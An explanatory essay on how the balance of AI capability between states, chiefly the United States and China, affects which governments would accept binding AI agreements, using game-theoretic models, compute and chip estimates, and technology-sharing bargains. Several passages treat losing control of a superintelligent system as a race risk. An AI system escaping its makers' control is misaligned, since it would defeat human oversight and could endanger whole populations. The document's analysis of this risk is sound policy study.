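# How the balance of power between states shapes who accepts binding AI agreements

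## Background: unequal states and the distribution of AI power

States that negotiate limits on a powerful technology rarely start out equal. In 1921 a few navies owned most of the world's battleships, and in 1946 only one country had the atomic bomb. AI is also unevenly distributed at the end of 2026, with American companies building the strongest models, Chinese companies some months behind, and most countries building nothing comparable. States can refuse a treaty and keep building, so anyone who proposes one has to explain why the strongest state would accept limits on a technology it leads in, and why a weaker state would accept limits that keep it behind.

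A leading state is ahead in the technology under negotiation, while a following state is behind but could still develop or use it. What each will accept depends on its outside option, which is what it expects to get if it stays out of an agreement or if nobody reaches one. A state that expects to win a race has a good outside option, so it will want a good offer. A state that expects to fall further behind has a poor outside option, but it may still prefer this to an agreement that makes its inferior position legally binding.

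A regime is the set of treaties, bodies, export rules and habits that together govern a technology between states. Regimes are hardest to build around dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and AI is difficult even by that standard. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology. Nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche and needs infrastructure that outsiders can observe, while civilian and military AI are deeply intertwined and often do the same things.

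Unlike a declaration or voluntary pledge, a binding agreement obliges states under international law, but the practical difference can be smaller than it sounds. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) concludes that if a treaty's members cannot switch off one another's AI development, the great powers among them would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation.

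A government usually joins a treaty in two steps. It signs, which signals that it intends to join, and later ratifies, often after a vote in its legislature. The terms bind it only once it has ratified. A state that did not sign in time can join later by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification. Some governments sign but do not ratify. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate voted it down three years later.

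### Models: a lead of months

Finke expects the incentives to join an AI treaty to be sensitive to the gap between the leading state and the next one. The gap between the United States and China varies greatly depending on whether it is measured by the quality of their models, how much compute (chips and processing capacity) they have, their ability to make chips, or how widely people use their models.

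Finke puts the American lead in models at about seven months, citing Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Others think the lead has since shrunk. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that a gap people had put at six to nine months was now perhaps three to five. He did not say whether he meant the gap between American and Chinese models or between closed and open ones.

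Customers can use a closed model but can't download it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far the best open-weight models lagged by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched their scores on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

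That comparison, which sorts models by access, matches a US–China comparison only at the very top, where the best open-weight model is Chinese and the best closed one is American. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, so China leads by about three months in open weights. A Chinese company could also keep its best model closed, and Raschka's figure would then overstate how far China is behind. Hidden American models would make the figure understate the gap, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private.

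The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later, only because a month had passed. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI finds that the leading open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

The size of the gap also depends on which skill is measured. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the same two groups on hacking and cyber defence alone and found a gap of six to seven months. In May, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei runs a competing company, so his estimate deserves some caution, but it is consistent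 with Barry's measurement. For a security treaty, a lead in cyber capability is arguably more relevant than a lead on a general index, and it seems to be about twice as long.

### Compute: a lead of multiples

The gap in compute is much greater. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling units at a site in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the buildings could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips fill the racks. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual yardstick, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the range would be about an eighth.

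Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found just two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so the comparison is fair for each country's biggest facilities, but it is a poor guide to national totals. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Segal writes that the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. GPUs are the processors that train and run AI models. Five to one is a large ratio, but it is far below fourteen to one. The figures are also a year and a half old, which is a long time in this field.

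Both numbers are based on where the machines are located. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly twelve times the capacity at Horinger, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. China would look far weaker under a treaty that counted chips by territory than under one that counted them by user, so negotiators would have to choose a counting method before they could agree on any limit.

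### Chips and the states that make them

China's difficulty starts with chip production. Under American export controls, Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and each one is less powerful. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the two shortfalls and estimate that Huawei produces roughly 25 times less total computing power.

Other estimates put Huawei further behind. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory will narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will widen from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, these ratios would put Huawei some 200-fold behind in 2026 and about 100-fold behind in 2028. A CFR analysis arguing for export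 controls is also near the high end, estimating that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. The difference between the 25-fold and 200-fold estimates may depend on how much stockpiled or imported memory each calculation allows for. On any of these figures, the gap in chips is much larger than the gap in models, and Chinese labs have evidently learned to do a great deal with fewer or weaker chips.

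Nvidia designs its chips, but their manufacture depends on several countries. These countries trail in developing AI models but hold a part of the supply chain that nobody can quickly replace.

| Place | What it holds | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The only machines that print the finest chip patterns, using extreme ultraviolet light | ASML |
| Taiwan | Manufacture and packaging of most advanced AI chips | TSMC |
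| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung |
| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals, silicon wafers, coating and inspection equipment | Tokyo Electron, Shin-Etsu |
| United States | Chip design, design software, etching and deposition tools, some memory | Nvidia, Synopsys, Applied Materials |
| China | A separate and less advanced chain for its own market | Huawei, SMIC |

Segal lists Japan, South Korea and the European Union among the "middle AI powers", which hope for an advantage in some part of the technology because they cannot match the two leaders across all of it. Some already have one in the chip supply chain. The Dutch government has no frontier model to give up in a negotiation, but its decisions about one company's exports affect how fast anyone else can build one. "Leading" and "following" therefore describe a state's position in one technology, and a state that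 follows in models may lead in chipmaking equipment. Taiwan hosts the most important chip factories, but it is not a member of the United Nations and most treaties are closed to it, so an AI regime would have to include it in some other way.

### Use

China's position looks strongest in the use of AI, because its companies give away so many of their models. Executives told Axios in July that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter as customers balked at the price of flagship models. One said that for routine work, a model costing up to fifty times less could be good enough. These accounts don't measure market share.

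Segal reports that the middle powers hope spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it. If they are right, a following state can gain a good deal from AI without training a frontier model, and may have little reason to object to limits on those who do. Models that have already been downloaded would also keep working if two governments agreed to stop training stronger systems.

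### A lead that may compound

Unlike a battleship, a capable AI model can help build its successor by writing code and running experiments for the company that owns it. The state that is ahead may therefore also advance faster, and its lead could grow even if it makes no further effort to outspend its rival.

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research comes from a single company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied research there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. The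 estimated pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

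Researchers disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that progress requires chips for testing ideas as well as researchers' labour. If labour and experimental compute count equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra guesses that it currently takes about ten times as much, because easy ideas run out.

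Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers had become so productive would also have bought them more chips for experiments. On that assumption, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. If experimental compute accounts for much of the speed-up, a lead compounds mainly for a state rich in chips, and a treaty limiting research compute could slow that compounding. If AI labour accounts for most of the speed-up, a following state that obtains a strong model also gets much of the acceleration.

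If the leading state's progress compounds, published gaps could look fairly stable while the real distance grows quickly. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and doubles its pace while the follower continues as before. After a year, the follower would need nineteen months to reach the leader's position at that point. But Raschka's method, which looks back to the day when the leader passed the follower's present level, would show a lag of only nine and a half months.

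The assumption is strong, because Chinese labs also use AI in their research. The public record of 2026 doesn't show a runaway lead either. Lambert thinks the gap narrowed during the same months in which METR found Anthropic speeding up. A compounding lead between states remains a plausible forecast, but the evidence so far comes from inside one American company.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that rapid AI self-improvement could give one state a decisive advantage. They also warn that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. They report other analysts' doubts, including some analysts' expectation that espionage would make any such advantage short-lived. Rivals may act on the forecast despite these doubts.

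The AI treaty that Finke considers would cap the computing power used to train a model, whereas a ceiling on battleships directly limits the number of battleships. Finke expects models to keep improving under the cap through better data and algorithms, so two states could both respect the same limit while the gap between them widened.

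## What leading and following states each gain by joining

A state that rejects an AI agreement will probably continue the race. It may reject even an agreement that would leave it better off than it is today, because it expects to gain more by winning.

### The entry condition

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, model this comparison with two rival powers. They set the value of the agreement at 1 for each side, which represents a world where the rough balance of power holds and the two sides avoid the major risks together. Winning the race is worth U(W) and losing it is worth 0. With probability P(doom), the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI systems, which is also worth 0. P(win) is a state's chance of winning the race if there is no catastrophe.

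A state inside the agreement can always cheat and restart the race. It has no reason to do so as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(win) < 1

Aarne and Petrie take, for example, U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1. The first two terms multiply to 1.35, so cheating is worthwhile only for a state that puts its chance of winning above 1/1.35, or about 0.74. They think chip-based monitoring could expose a violation early enough to make such odds very unlikely, since the other side would resume racing from nearly the same position.

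Nobody has measured either U(W) or the chance of catastrophe. A government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity would put U(W) between 2 and 10, and one content with what it has would put it near 1, so 1.5 is a compromise. The 10% chance of catastrophe is based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because those answers allowed for possible cooperation between countries, and a race without cooperation is presumably more dangerous. They add that governments that saw very little danger would be unlikely to negotiate.

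The threshold moves a lot when these guesses change. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56% chance of victory is enough to make cheating attractive, and P(doom) would have to rise to about a third to bring the threshold back to where it was. Beyond a certain level of danger even a sure winner should stay in. That happens when P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third if winning is worth 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print this limit as 1/U(W), but it doesn't follow from their inequality.)

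### When one state is ahead

Both states make the same comparison when deciding whether to join, but they start from different positions. Aarne and Petrie argue that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join, given plausible values, and that the laggard could offer concessions if the leader held back from joining. They don't work through this case numerically, so the figures in the rest of this discussion are an extension of their model.

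Suppose winning is still worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is still 10%, but the leader has an 80% chance of winning and the follower 20%. The leader's outside option is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, and the follower's is worth 0.27. An equal pact, worth 1 to each, would leave the leader 0.08 worse off than racing and the follower 0.73 better off, so the leader would refuse it. But if the follower also offered the leader a concession worth between 0.08 and 0.73, both would be better off than racing, and the leader would have reason to agree.

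The follower makes that concession to the leader, whereas technology sharing benefits the follower. The follower might accept a lower ceiling or more intrusive inspections, or it might offer something unrelated to AI, such as access to its markets.

Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, so treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is harsh. If losing is worth 0.4, the leader's outside option rises to 1.152 and the follower's to 0.558. Both have less to fear from the race, so the range of concessions both would accept shrinks to between 0.152 and 0.442.

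Beliefs about catastrophe can remove the need for a concession altogether. The table keeps the 80–20 odds and varies the danger.

| Chance that racing ends in catastrophe | Leader's outside option, losing worth 0 | Follower's, losing worth 0 | Leader's, losing worth 0.4 | Follower's, losing worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.56 |
| 17% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
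| 22% | 0.94 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

The leader accepts equal terms once its outside option, the value it expects from racing, falls below 1. This takes a P(doom) above about 0.17 if losing is worth nothing, or about 0.22 if losing is worth 0.4. At a P(doom) of 0.3, the leader could make a concession and still do better than by racing. The follower would sign the equal pact even if it saw no danger, because it expects to lose. Persuading governments that a race is dangerous therefore matters most for the government that expects to win.

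A bigger lead means the follower must concede more, but it doesn't rule out a deal. In the first example, the race is worth 1.35 to the two states together, however they split the odds, and the pact is worth 2. That surplus leaves room for the follower's concessions. A deal becomes impossible only if the race is worth more than the pact to the two states combined. If winning were worth 3, for instance, the race would be worth 2.7 in total and no concession could satisfy both sides.

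This depends on some generous assumptions. One is that the two states' gains are comparable and transferable, so the leader receives the full value of whatever the follower gives up. If half the value were lost in the transfer, the follower would have to give up 0.16 to deliver 0.08. Another is that there are only two players, although outsiders could keep building AI while both of them paused.

The most doubtful assumption may be that the two governments hold the same beliefs. Suppose losing is worth 0.4, and the leader puts its chance of winning at 80% while the follower thinks the race is even. The follower then values racing at 0.855 and would concede no more than 0.145, just under the 0.152 the leader demands. The deal fails, although both governments believe racing is worse than a fair pact. Disagreement that large is plausible, since even analysts differ widely over the size of the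 American lead.

### Gains compared with a rival

The discussion so far has assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff. Scholars of international relations have long debated what happens when states also care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival. The best-known statement of the relative-gains argument is Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Grieco was writing against the liberal institutionalists, who held that international institutions can help states cooperate even without a world government. He replied that they had misread the realist view of how the lack of a world government affects states. A partner's gains may later become a threat. In a passage quoted in Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), Grieco argues that a state will decline to join an arrangement, or will leave it, if its partners gain relatively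 more, even when its own gains are large.

This would narrow the range of acceptable AI deals but not eliminate it. In the earlier example, where losing is worth 0, any concession between 0.08 and 0.73 would do. The follower gets almost all the benefit at 0.08, and the leader does at 0.73. If each state subtracted from its own gain whatever extra its rival receives, the leader would want at least 0.30 and the follower would give at most 0.51. If the two cared only about the comparison, the only acceptable deal would be a concession of about 0.405, which gives each side the same gain. Two governments that can't agree on who is ahead would struggle to find that figure.

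Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that states' worry about a partner gaining more than they do matters most when there are exactly two states, and fades quickly as more join. When many states take part, one that does slightly worse than one partner may still pull ahead of the rest. This gives little reason for optimism about frontier AI, where the contest is mainly between the United States and China. But it helps explain why middle powers might be easier to recruit. The Netherlands, for example, need not worry much if Japan gains more than it does from a treaty.

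Snidal also found that relative gains matter far less unless the underlying situation is already a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Whether an AI race has that structure is disputed.

Robert Powell, also in 1991, argued that a state should care about a rival's relative gain only if the rival could turn it into force. If war would do little enough damage to be a real option, the rival could later use its advantage to attack, so cooperation is hard to sustain. If war would be ruinous, states can accept unequal gains. Powell's states want only to do well for themselves, and they care about the gap because of what a rival might do with it. A blog post that recommends his work, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), objects to the distinction between absolute and relative gains, arguing that dividing any contested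 good is relative. When India accepts the status quo in a dispute with China, China keeps what it has and India gets less than it wanted, even if goodwill follows.

For AI, Powell's condition depends largely on nuclear weapons. A lead would be a usable advantage if it allowed one state to find and destroy its rival's missiles and submarines. Analysts disagree about whether AI could ever make this possible. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would struggle to overcome. If he is right, losing the race would be less frightening and winning it less valuable. With winning worth 1.1 and losing worth 0.8, the leader's outside option drops to about 0.94 and it accepts equal terms. Protecting both sides' deterrents could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, provided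 it reduces the value of winning as well as the harm of losing.

Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that an unequal deal is dangerous only if the state that gains more cannot commit itself not to exploit its new strength. Even then, the two states could often adjust the split to keep their bargaining power unchanged. Relative gains can therefore block a deal that would benefit both only if that state cannot make the commitment and the two cannot adjust the split this way.

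Fearon also points out that little of the evidence fits the theory. Grieco had studied trade talks between the United States and the European Community, where each side certainly bargained for advantage, but Fearon finds little sign that either feared military threats or economic extortion from the other. A rivalry over AI comes closer to meeting the theory's conditions. A government can hardly promise to forget what it has learned from its models, and better algorithms could still shift the balance under a treaty that caps computing power. If a lead compounds, the usual remedy of retaliating in kind may also fail, because the injured state could be too weak to do so by the time it noticed the violation.

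### Which deal, and how long to hold out for it

Any concession between 0.08 and 0.73 is better for both states than racing, but the follower would like to concede 0.08 and the leader would like to receive 0.73. Stephen Krasner, writing in 1991 about global communications, argued that disputes of this kind are more common between states than the fear of cheating. In these disputes, several agreements would benefit everyone, but the parties rank them differently, and power decides which one they adopt. In Fearon's model, this happens because the state that suffers less without an agreement can hold out longer, so it gets the deal it prefers.

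In the usual picture of the AI race, the more patient state would be the United States, and the terms would land near its end of the range. But a state's patience also depends on how much danger it sees. Suppose American officials came to believe that racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, while Chinese officials put it at 5%. The leader would then be more anxious to settle and would lose some of its bargaining power. Each side therefore has a reason to sound less worried than it is, which makes public statements about AI risk weak evidence of what a government would sign. For example, a leader that privately put the danger at 20% would accept equal terms in the first example, but it could ask for 0.14 by behaving as though the figure were 5%.

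Theorists of cooperation had long argued that agreements are easier to keep when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats then has more to lose. Fearon agrees but adds that this long future also makes agreements harder to reach. He splits cooperation into a bargaining phase, in which states settle the terms, and an enforcement phase, in which they carry them out. If the terms will hold for decades, a slightly better share is worth a long delay, so both sides hold out longer than they would over an agreement that will soon lapse.

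His best example is a memo of June 1955 by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state. Dulles believed that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He wrote that this gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, which "should not be cheaply relinquished". Washington thought the arms race was expensive but preferred to wait because it expected Moscow to give way first. An American official today could make much the same argument about the gap in AI chips.

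A leading state gains by waiting only if its lead lasts. In the example where losing is worth 0, if the leader's chance of winning fell from 80% to 70%, the value of its outside option would drop from 1.08 to about 0.95, and it would accept the equal pact it had turned down. A leader that expects its rival to catch up should therefore settle early, while it can still extract a concession. If it expects its progress to compound, it should wait, and the follower should seek a quick agreement. The evidence on whether the American lead is growing is mixed, which may be enough to keep both sides waiting.

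Fearon's evidence is only suggestive. Border disputes and civil wars, where a settlement would bind the parties for a very long time, often drag on for years, while states quickly agree on short-lived matters such as a joint intervention in currency markets. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, the key concessions came only as the American negotiators' legal authority was about to run out. Fearon concedes that he can offer only broad comparisons, and that complexity or domestic politics can also slow talks down. States also rarely start serious talks about a deal they think nobody could enforce, so a scholar who studies only actual negotiations will find few that failed over enforcement. The lack of serious bargaining over a binding AI treaty could mean that the two powers are holding out for better terms, but it could equally mean that neither believes it could verify the other's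 compliance.

If Fearon is right, states would bargain harder over a permanent AI treaty than over one lasting three years. But a state has less reason to give up a training programme under a short treaty, because its rival may soon restart one.

In talks among many states, a state that holds out risks the others agreeing without it. Fearon cites the negotiations over the Single European Act, in which France and Germany raised the prospect of their own free trade area whenever talks with Britain stalled. Nobody can credibly threaten to conclude a frontier AI treaty without the United States or China. The threat would work on many following states, though less well on one that controls part of the chip supply chain.

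### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

The leader in these examples refuses equal terms because it thinks winning is worthwhile. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disputes that belief. It starts from the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. It argues that these assumptions make the race self-defeating.

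If the advantage were decisive, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see few ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The leader might hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs huge data centres. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that neither side would have time for safety. Espionage makes the leader's position worse, because a rival can keep up by stealing the research, and has more reason to attack if it cannot.

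A leader that avoided war would still have to control what it had built. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because gradual improvement would give other states time to respond. But a sudden leap also leaves the least time to test methods of control, and a system able to defeat foreign militaries would be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely they would be to lose control. Even if they kept it, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, which could end liberal democracy in the United States even though Americans had entered the race to defend it.

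They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and races only if it expects the other to race. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which contradicts their definition.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so even poor verification would be good enough.

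The result depends almost entirely on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is ten times as good as a mutual race, whereas in the extended example the leader slightly prefers the race. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want mainly to survive and have little interest in dominance, which puts U(W), Aarne and Petrie's term for the value of winning, close to 1. If it were exactly 1, the leader's outside option would be worth 0.72 and it would gladly sign. If Katzke and Futerman's assumption holds, relative gains should matter less too, because Snidal's warning applied mainly to prisoner's dilemmas.

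Another of their examples shows how fragile restraint can be. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance no better than human extinction, they will build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% could change that decision, even if no one in Washington became more worried about AI itself.

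Governments may well accept risks of this size. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were lagging behind a rival. That matches the worked example, where a leader refuses equal terms at any danger up to about 17%. Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for lack of concrete evidence, and a leader who does that has no reason to value the prize less because of the danger.

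A large lead might also make racing safer. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should get well ahead, use part of its lead to improve safety, and then negotiate from a position of strength. Aarne and Petrie similarly note that a state very likely to win could give up some of its dominance to lower the risk. If caution halved the danger to 5%, the leader's outside option would rise from 1.08 to 1.14, so it would demand more to join an agreement. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan requires China to do nothing while it loses the race, and then either to accept American terms or to be disarmed with tolerable losses. They add that it requires an American government willing to use the lead for safety, and they see little sign of one.

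Some sceptics think the leading state should refuse an agreement on any terms. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants an agreement because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else while it speeds up. They write that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They recommend moving as fast as possible and denying rivals the technology rather than seeking their cooperation.

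Their claim that the follower gains more from equal terms matches the worked example, where the follower gains 0.73 and the leader loses 0.08. This gives the leader a good reason to demand a concession, but it doesn't show that every concession would be too small. Their argument about cheating is a stronger objection, because the risk of cheating lowers the value of the pact itself. Suppose the leader sees a 30% chance that its rival will cheat undetected, and counts that as a defeat worth 0. The pact is then worth only 0.7 to the leader, which would accept equal terms only if it put the danger at about 42% or more, up from about 17%. Few governments are likely to believe in a danger that large, so a leader this suspicious would need much better verification before it considered the rest of the terms.

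Dodge and Hochberg support their prediction with China's conduct under trade agreements, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, and Soviet and Russian violations of arms treaties. These are fair reasons for suspicion, but they don't show that China would cheat on an agreement it thought was keeping it safe. Their conclusion also leaves out the danger of losing control of AI, which is the main reason a leading state might want limits.

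China may not have entered the race that Dodge and Hochberg want to win. Rendall and colleagues find that, in public, China neither talks nor acts as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which would be odd during a race. If they are right, a leader that follows Dodge and Hochberg's advice could start the race it fears, because China would have more reason to race if it saw the United States racing.

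## How the size of the lead affects a technology-sharing bargain

In the examples so far, the follower made the concession because the leader needed a reason to give up a race it expected to win. A leader that fears being overtaken, or fears the accidents a hurried rival might cause, could instead reward the follower for staying out of the race. The obvious reward to offer is technology.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a technology-sharing deal would hold with no higher authority to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states use nuclear technology peacefully. Their case study is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons and gained a claim to civilian nuclear help. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, has released the study as a preliminary working paper.

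### How the bargain works

Two states each hold a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole discoveries, and the leader starts at least one discovery ahead. In every period each state decides whether to do research. Research lowers a state's payoff by 1 and has a fixed probability, the same for both states, of producing a new discovery. Research by either state also risks a failure, such as an accident, that harms both.

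Each discovery has immediate value. If both states have the discovery, they split its value, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets all of it. One future discovery will be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Neither state knows how far away it is, and each new discovery at the frontier has the same chance of being that breakthrough. In every period after one state reaches it first, that state receives a prize and the other suffers a loss.

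At the end of each period, the leader may share any part of its extra knowledge with the follower. The follower can use what it receives without risking a failure, because the leader has already tested it.

Under the bargain, the follower stops all research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the follower does any research or the leader fails to share, the deal ends for good and both go back to what they would have done without it. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The follower gains knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only the leader is experimenting. The leader's research continues at full speed, so the bargain restrains AI development much less than a pause would.

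### Leads that are too small and too large

Without a deal, the outcome depends on the everyday benefits of AI, meaning the value of a discovery before the breakthrough. If these benefits are small, research isn't worthwhile for a state with little hope of winning, so a follower that is far enough behind gives up and the leader doesn't need to offer it anything. If the benefits are somewhat larger, the follower would keep racing even with no real hope of winning, and the leader may still share technology just to avoid the failures the follower would cause. In both cases a large enough lead prevents the race, which Stafford and Trager call the "Hopeless Laggard" effect.

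When everyday benefits rise to a middle range, a large lead no longer helps. The follower would race at any distance, and a leader far ahead would rather tolerate that than keep sharing its discoveries. If the gains from winning and the harm from losing are also large, a deal works only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks" effect. This effect also requires frequent discoveries, each unlikely to bring the breakthrough. If everyday benefits are higher still, no gap allows a deal.

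In the numerical example, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Under the bargain, the breakthrough would take 25 periods on average. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period, the winner gains 1 per period, and the loser loses 4.

| Gap in discoveries | Follower, if losing costs 4 | Leader, if losing costs 4 | Follower, if losing costs 1 | Leader, if losing costs 1 |
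|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| 3 or more | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

At a gap of 1, the follower rejects the deal because its chance of winning is too good to give up. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing. When the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1, the follower would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader wouldn't.

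Lower stakes can make the leader unwilling to share a discovery. By sharing, the leader loses half the discovery's value, or 0.45 per period forever. At the model's discount rate of about 5% per period, that loss is equivalent to about 8.6 today. If the loser of the race is worse off by 4 per period, the difference between winning and losing is 5 per period, or 95 today if the race were decided at once. Sharing would then be worthwhile if it raised the leader's chance of winning by nine percentage points. If the loser is worse off by only 1 per period, the difference is worth 38 today, and the leader would need an increase of more than 22 points. This calculation leaves out the failures that sharing prevents.

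Higher stakes make a leader more likely to sign a technology-sharing bargain, because the leader keeps the prize and shares technology to make sure of it. They had the opposite effect in the earlier examples, where an equal pact required the leader to give up the prize.

Stafford and Trager prove the Hopeless Laggard effect but rely partly on numerical computation for the Goldilocks effect, so the Goldilocks result is less secure. The narrow window in the table also depends on the numbers they chose, and with other values a deal works at more than one gap.

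### Why money can fail where technology works

Neither regular payments nor a single large one would sustain the deal, although money seems simpler than sharing technology and wouldn't give the follower knowledge to use in a later race. Suppose the leader pays the follower in each period to do no research. The leader keeps making discoveries, so the gap widens. Eventually the follower may be so far behind that it wouldn't race even without the money, and the leader can stop paying. The follower expects this and would rather return to the race while it still has a chance. The leader expects that too, so it stops paying even earlier. By this reasoning the deal unravels back to the first payment. A single large payment fails because the follower can take the money and race.

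Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the gap constant. A follower that stays two discoveries behind can threaten to race as credibly after ten years as at the start, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise.

Stafford and Trager find some cases where only payments work and others where both payments and technology sharing do. Payments are most likely to break down when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off, because the follower can then predict when the money will stop. If payments hold, they have the advantage that the follower falls further behind, so an unexpected event is less likely to bring it back into the race.

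A leader in AI could also let the follower use its models over the internet without revealing how they work. Stafford and Trager mention this option alongside payments, and it would probably have the same weakness. The follower would learn little that would help it build its own models, and the leader could cut off access once it was far enough ahead.

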